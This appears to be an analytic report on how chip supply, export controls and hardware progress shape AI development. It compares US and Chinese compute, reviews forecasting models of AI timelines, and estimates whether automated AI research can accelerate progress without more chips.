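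All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Developers on both sides may have better ones that they haven't released.

### How DeepSeek trained with slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and published its methods in a technical report in December 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

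DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers to double their speed. To limit rounding errors, its engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and regularly moved running totals into 32-bit form. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

The slow links were a bigger problem. DeepSeek spread V3's experts across many servers, and exchanging data between them took about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that waited for each exchange to finish would have been idle about half the time. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. They also had the chips calculate on one batch while another batch's data was in transit. Nearly all of the communication then took place during calculation, which offset much of the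 effect of the export rules.

These methods reduced DeepSeek's need for chips but didn't end the shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. According to Hindustan Times, the company has restricted its chatbot since mid-November 2026 to free up chips for training.

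### Why a large compute gap means a lag of months

A lag of seven months may seem too short for such a large gap in compute. But capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a large gap costs less time than it appears to. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to released models, a developer with less compute but equally good methods is behind by:

lag in years = k × ln(compute gap) ÷ yearly gain at the frontier

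The frontier gained 0.55 units a year on their scale. The table uses their average for k, 0.168, and the lowest and highest values from Meta's LLaMA families.

| Compute gap | Lag at k = 0.12 | Lag at k = 0.168 | Lag at k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 5 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10× | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 25× | 8 months | 12 months | 14 months |

If American developers have three-quarters of the world's compute and Chinese developers have an eighth, the gap is sixfold, and the formula gives roughly the lag that Epoch AI observed. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck. Chinese compute is also split among many developers, so the gap between the leading laboratories could be larger than sixfold. Even so, the short lag is not evidence that chips are unimportant.

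The 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output would mean a lag of around a year for Chinese developers. They have avoided some of that lag by renting, stockpiling and smuggling chips. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. They also report that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips.

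Followers can also save compute by copying published methods and skipping experiments that others have shown to fail. Some may also train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers secure the gains of each new generation of American models. In April 2026 the White House accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot, one of the companies accused, has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

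Nobody has measured how many months each of these advantages is worth. A developer can get near the frontier without the newest chips, as DeepSeek did with H800s. It is unclear whether a developer could have done the same with Chinese chips alone, because nearly all the successful models used Nvidia's.

### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred substitutes

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of compute shortages. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that having less advanced compute "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the company's training schedule. These people have first-hand knowledge, but they could also use a shortage to excuse a late model. American companies are short of chips too, so some of the slowdown might have happened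 without any controls.

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that cutting China off encourages it to build chips that the United States can't control. Huawei's production fits this view, rising from 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI expects it to nearly double in 2026. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the controls, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported.

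That claim looks premature while Huawei makes less than 4% of Nvidia's output and depends partly on foreign memory. China's government named AI hardware as a weakness in its 2017 development plan, five years before the first controls, so it would have supported domestic chips anyway. The Institute for Progress argues that selling H200s to China would do little to slow this effort, because China can guarantee demand for its own chips by restricting foreign ones. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to use Huawei's chips, but they have also kept Huawei and SMIC from buying the equipment and memory they need to make more.

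The Institute for Progress calculated that if the United States lifted the limits on older chips, Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. It also estimated that unlimited H200 sales would have cut the American advantage in computing capacity produced in 2026 from at least 21-fold to less than 7-fold. Slower chips are therefore a modest handicap for a developer who can buy enough of them, and a limit on the number of chips is a larger one.

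The November rule is the strictest test so far because it restricts the rented chips that Chinese companies used for their largest runs. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Lin says the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 from November 2026 into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all its overseas compute. Chan expects that American efforts to block distillation will affect smaller updates first, and that the loss of rented chips will delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

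## How forecasts of AI timelines depend on chip progress

Forecasters have built models to estimate when AI will reach milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything people can. Most of these models track effective compute, which grows partly because chips improve. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

years = log(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

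Several of the forecasts assume that chip performance per dollar or per unit of silicon improves 1.35- to 1.4-fold a year. At 1.4-fold a year, performance doubles about every two years. One way to compare how much the forecasts depend on this assumption is to estimate how much later each milestone would arrive if chips improved half as fast, at 1.18-fold a year, so that performance doubled about every four years.

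### Biological anchors

The oldest forecasts of this kind compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a human. GPT-3, the leading model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra made several guesses, called biological anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and the largest counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the guesses spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra then estimated how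 fast compute would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on it and how fast algorithms would improve. Her median date for such an AI was in the early 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that Cotra's assumptions about the price of compute and about spending were close to what happened. The large error was in algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve 1.3-fold a year, but they improved about 3-fold. Cotra based the 1.3-fold estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for more general AI.

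Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. In a later review, John Crox used Epoch AI's data and companies' plans for the next few years to estimate growth of 10.7-fold a year. Correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have raised the 3.6 to about 8.3. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out.

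The table applies the simple formula to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, starting in 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Chips improve 1.4× a year | Half as fast | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year (Cotra's assumptions) | 21.6 years | 24.8 years | 29.3 years |
| 10.7× a year (Crox's figure) | 11.7 years | 12.6 years | 13.6 years |

Halving the rate of chip progress delays the forecast by more than three years at Cotra's growth rate, but by only 11 months at Crox's. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the total time needed, so a difference in chips has less time to add up. The calculation uses a round figure of twelve orders of magnitude for the gap, and the date it gives, 2042, is about a decade earlier than Cotra's own median.

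The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. The objection has some merit at Cotra's growth rate, since a complete halt in chip progress would have delayed the milestone by nearly eight years, but it is weaker at the faster rate, where the delay would be only two years.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the fall in compute prices and for algorithmic progress. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

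### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach in 2023 by simulating what happens as AI begins to do economically useful work. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model includes software research, hardware research and rising spending on training. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson describes how more capable AI attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper and allows still more capable AI. Slower chips therefore cause a larger delay than the simple formula suggests, because they also postpone this investment and research.

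Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040 or 2043, depending on the account, and had the same 3.6-fold growth in effective compute as Cotra's. When Crox put in Epoch AI's newer figures, the date moved to 2030. Little of that shift came from chip prices, which Davidson had also forecast fairly well.

Chips could also affect the speed of change after AI starts to automate work. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

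Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that links AI development to the whole economy, starting with the cost of computing. An H100 at $30,000 can do about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of its price, so chips capable of 10³⁰ FLOP in a year would cost about $1 trillion, even at full utilisation. If performance per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year, that cost would fall to $186 billion after five years. At half that pace, it would fall to $430 billion. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year over the same period, they alone would reduce the cost to about $4 billion.

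*GATE* has no fixed rate of chip progress. Instead, the rate depends on how much companies spend on hardware research and how good the chips already are:

yearly growth in hardware efficiency = θ × (hardware efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

θ sets the overall pace and λ sets how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. With φ at 0.2, for example, every doubling of efficiency would slow further progress by 13% unless research spending rose. A slowdown in investment would therefore reduce both the number of chips companies buy and the rate at which new chips improve. *GATE* also sets physical limits on efficiency and makes compute more expensive when companies try to expand too quickly.

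Better chips help less than better algorithms in this model, because they add capacity only when someone buys them. Suppose the world owns $300 billion of chips and buys another $300 billion. If the new chips are twice as efficient, total capacity is 1.5 times what it would have been with more of the old ones. If algorithms become twice as efficient instead, the effective capacity of every chip doubles, including those already installed.

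Faster inference also affects these forecasts. *GATE* assumes that a developer can, within limits, make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI compute for longer on each task. In one of its examples, 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to 10 times as much training compute. With median settings, GATE forecasts AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

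### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a leading company has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Its hardware assumptions come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that each year chips will do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon and factories will make 1.65 times as much AI silicon. Together these would increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

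The leading company's share of that compute would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of that growth, close to their share of past growth in training compute. If chips improved half as fast, the world would reach 100 million H100-equivalents about eight months later. If they didn't improve, it would take about 20 months longer.

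Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is 50% more than its actual peak. But his forecast of the world's total compute, 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, was slightly below Epoch AI's current estimate of about 20 million sold by then. A forecaster can be wrong about a particular chip and still come close on total compute, because the number of chips can make up the difference.

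Dean also predicted that factory capacity would limit chip production more tightly after 2027, slowing its growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Better chips would then account for more than half of the growth in the world's compute, even if chips improved no faster than before.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since replaced their model. With median settings, the old one predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, meaning AI that programs as well as a company's best engineers, much faster and in many copies. The new AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference:

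| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | about 1 year |
| Other updated estimates | about 1 year |

Chips are only part of the compute-and-staff adjustment, so slower chip progress accounts for less than one of the five years. The shape of METR's time-horizon trend, which is disputed, has a much larger effect on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expects each doubling of the time horizon to come faster than the last. Under that assumption, the model forecasts full automation of coding in 2029, compared with 2034 if the doublings are steady. If they are steady but take only about four months each, as they have recently, the forecast is 2030.

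METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing this one assumption can shift the date from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33 that doesn't use time horizons at all. Its central formula gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

share automated = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × ln(effective compute ÷ E)))

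E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly more compute automates the rest. Algorithms initially improve about 5-fold a year. Their later progress depends on researchers' labour, compute and how much harder new ideas become to find.

Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then slows to 2-fold a year in 2030 and 1.25-fold in 2058. The forecast of 99% automation in 2032 therefore includes some slowdown in compute growth. The date is most sensitive to the parameter v and to how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

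The middle of Kwa's ranges gives a rough estimate of how much slower chips would delay AI. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, reaching 99% would take roughly a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. With compute growing 2.6-fold and algorithms improving 5-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years. Halving chip progress adds about 5 months if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, and about 15 months if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute. The calculation leaves out the extra research AI would do, which would bring the date forward, and the slowdown after 2029, which would push it back.

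### Time horizons when compute slows down

Whether algorithms slow down along with compute is the main question in the work of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

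growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ is how much extra experiments help and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

growth in time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The researchers estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, so ten times the compute for both training and experiments would make the horizon about 7.7 times as long once the experiments had improved the algorithms.

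Between 2019 and 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates. If the formula holds, the elasticity must have been constant, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The formula treats all compute alike, so a slowdown in compute growth has the same effect whether chips improve less or companies buy fewer of them.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the elasticity was constant within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, much as Ho and colleagues used LLaMA families to isolate the effect of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each developer had split its compute between model size and training text. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence,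 and they inferred some of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. It assumes that spending will then keep growing at the rate projected for the end of that period, and that chips will keep getting cheaper at the rate of 2018 to 2025. The slowdown, which begins around 2028, therefore comes entirely from slower growth in spending.

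| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a milestone that is two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, and one that is four doublings away arrives 28 months late.

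The assumption most open to challenge is that experiments need only compute. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the formula changes little, since halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers might make a bigger difference if their number could grow much faster than a company's staff. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, also predicts that compute limits will slow progress somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would partly make up for it.

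The forecast dates are already too late. The simple trend put one-week tasks about 14 months before one-month tasks, so in late 2027 at the earliest, but METR's time horizon had reached about a working week by November 2026. The horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, which is about 10-fold growth a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so by their formula compute would also have to grow about 10-fold a year. OpenAI's total capacity grew only about 4-fold. Something else has sped up progress, perhaps the shift to reinforcement learning or AI's own help with research. The formula may still describe what happens when compute growth slows, but it can't fully explain recent progress.

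### What happens when spending stops rising

Chip progress matters much more once companies can't keep raising their budgets. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay considers implausible unless AI has become far more useful by then. If funding levelled off, growth would drop to 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper. The 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years to repeat.

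Combining these figures with Whitfill and colleagues' formula shows how much difference more chips would make. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months while compute grows 3.55-fold a year. The table gives the time to go from one-week tasks (40 working hours) to one-month tasks (about 167 hours).

| Spending | Chips improve 1.4× a year | Chips improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 14 months | 17 months |
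| Stays level | 4.5 years | 9 years |

Slower chip progress adds only two or three months to the wait if budgets are rising. When budgets are flat, chips are the only source of growth in compute, so halving the rate of chip progress doubles the wait. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, every figure in the table would be about half as large, in the same proportions.

Spending could also slow gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the size of a computing project adds about a year between planning and use. Investors also want to see results before they commit to much larger projects. If the earlier trend continued, the first trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

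Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and power can probably continue until 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is among the likelier reasons it might stop sooner. OpenAI's plans support continued growth for now. If it reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3-fold between 2023 and 2025. But newer chips do more computing per watt, so Epoch AI still expects another year of roughly 4-fold growth in leading laboratories' computing capacity.

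### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. Recent gains have depended heavily on letting models reason for longer, which adds to the cost of every use, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over millions of users. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that METR's graph leaves out the cost of having an AI agent complete these longer tasks, which he considers key information.

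He also points out that reinforcement learning works mainly for skills a computer can check. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because larger pretraining runs and newly built data centres should still bring some gains. He adds that METR's time horizons could keep rising even as costs rise sharply, since the benchmark is not very sensitive to cost. Their continued rise through November 2026 is therefore consistent with his prediction.

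Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this argument but expects the burden to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Suppose a new ability takes ten times as much inference compute. If chips provided 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and nothing else changed, the cost would take nearly seven years to return to its old level. If algorithms also became 3 times as efficient each year, it would take 1.6 years. Epoch AI also notes that Ord had little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably made it more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

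Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of using AI agents relative to the cost of people doing the same tasks had not risen across successive frontier models. When its analysis limited AI spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence that higher spending per task hasn't caused the trend so far, though costs could still rise later.

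*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* objects more broadly that even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years, with algorithms improving 3-fold and hardware 1.4-fold a year. This assumes algorithms would keep improving at that rate without a growing supply of compute for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic improvement would slow without that growth, so overall progress would slow much more.

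### Why forecasts that agree on chips differ by decades

The next table shows how much later each milestone would arrive if chips improved half as fast. The figures come from the simplified calculations above, which assume constant growth rates, not from runs of the full models.

| Forecast | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson, original growth rates | Twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 | 3.3 years, or more with Davidson's feedback |
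| The same, with Crox's figures | Twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 | 11 months |
| *GATE* | AGI | no fixed rate to halve |
| Dean | 100 million H100-equivalents | 8 months |
| METR | 99% of AI research automated | 5 to 15 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, rising spending | From one-week to one-month tasks | 2 to 3 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, level spending | From one-week to one-month tasks | 4.5 years |

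The delay is little more than a year unless spending stops rising or algorithms improve slowly. Disagreements about how much compute AGI needs can shift the date much further. At Crox's growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, each extra order of magnitude adds about a year, so a difference of ten orders of magnitude puts two forecasts about ten years apart. At Cotra's original growth rate, they would be 18 years apart. Cotra's anchors differed by twenty orders of magnitude, although the highest and lowest largely cancelled out in the average.

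Forecasters also mean different things by the arrival of advanced AI. The METR model forecasts when AI will automate AI research, the AI Futures Model when AI will automate coding, and Davidson's model when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. A company could automate its programming years before AI could do every other job.

Expert forecasts of AI timelines depend heavily on how a survey defines the milestone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. Both questions went to the same group of researchers, so different views about chips can't explain the 69-year gap. The answers also changed considerably depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the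 year in which it would reach a given probability.

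## Whether AI systems can speed up research and chip design without more chips

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. If these models can find better algorithms by writing more code and reasoning more, capability could improve quickly on existing chips. But researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute. If those experiments limit progress, thousands of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and hardware would matter more than it does today.

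### How well research labour can replace compute

Much of the dispute is about one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. A common formula for the pace of research, with equal weights for simplicity, is:

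pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Compute here means the compute available for experiments, and labour includes the work of AI systems. Both start at 1, so today's pace is also 1.

Suppose automation gives a company 100 times as much research labour and its compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the pace is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. More labour can't raise it above 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30, and more labour can raise it without limit.

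| σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 100× labour | Ceiling | Further gain from doubling compute after 100× labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 8% |

At a low σ, automated research makes faster chips more valuable, because compute becomes the scarce input. The number of researchers also limits how much extra compute can help. With σ at 0.5 and today's staff, unlimited compute would only double the pace, so a company would need both more chips and more researchers to go much faster.

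### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages and GPU rental prices, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, σ is the slope of a line:

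ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The slope, σ, was 2.58, which means that labour can substitute for compute very well. A second estimate used, instead of raw compute, the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. It gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

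The results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier models got bigger. Companies bought much more compute per employee as its price fell, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But the cost of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they needed them.

Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates for that year imply that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research as for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change the estimated σ, but a ratio that shifted over time would. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it means the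 number of frontier-scale experiments never changes.

The first estimate is also unstable, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but any value below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of research. With equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 would be about 300 times today's pace, so it would have little effect at first.

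Whitfill and Wu also worked out when automated research would lead to a software intelligence explosion, another name for the software-only singularity. Their equation is:

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × (current algorithms)^φ × (research input)^λ

θ sets the overall pace, φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ allows for the inefficiency of many researchers working at once. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, and earlier studies give mixed evidence on whether it does. If σ is below 1, research input hits a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. In that case a fixed team of humans could also have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

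### Davidson's case against an early bottleneck

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model also includes AI-driven research, had already answered the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Sceptics had taken their values of σ from other industries. In US manufacturing, for example, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to about 6 times its present pace. Across the full range of estimates Davidson cites, the limit runs from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

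Davidson doubts that these estimates apply. Economists usually make them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about 2, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was 6 times.

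Davidson's best argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that the compute they need grows as fast as the models do. Davidson answers that the compute used in training runs has grown faster than the world's supply for a decade, so companies can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

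That answer is incomplete because researchers may have been the scarcer input during those years. If so, losing some experiments would have done little harm. Automation would make researchers plentiful and could expose an existing shortage of chips for experiments.

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He rejects lower ceilings mainly because they seem implausible to him after talking to AI researchers. He calls the work a rough research note.

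Davidson and Houlden's later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten. Some newer models do not address experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves the other uses of compute in research to future work.

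### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a route that doesn't require knowing σ. They ask how much one extra point on the ECI adds to research, and whether that is enough to produce the next point. Progress accelerates without more compute or staff if:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

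They set the first term to 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. They set the third term to 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when its compute rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The second term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

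The actual gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to raise output roughly tenfold.

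Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's broader guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% and the 9% exceeds it. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point, which is below the threshold in either case.

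The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at any scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they help large models more. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

In a hypothetical case where training compute is fixed at 10, raising algorithmic efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. If algorithms work anything like this, automated research would produce a short burst of progress and then stall until more hardware was available.

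### What the laboratories report

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude gets the code for training a small model and has to make it run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

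A 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code wastes nearly all of the chip's time. Better use of the chip could make a frontier training run at 40% utilisation at most 2.5 times as fast. The test is good evidence that Claude can optimise code towards a fixed goal, but it is a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic can train its next model.

In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as one would expect if small experiments can't replace large ones.

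Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude leading a piece of work doesn't necessarily mean the work is finished sooner.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding-agent output a day, at the prices it charges customers. The top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth. The median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June, according to the programmer Simon Willison's description of OpenAI's chart. OpenAI's agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight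 hours.

Research results are harder to measure than inputs such as spending and working hours. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so agents alone don't explain the increase. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. When it restricted work on its Astra model that month, researchers moved to other models within a week and used about 85% of the freed capacity, so they evidently had many experiments waiting for chips.

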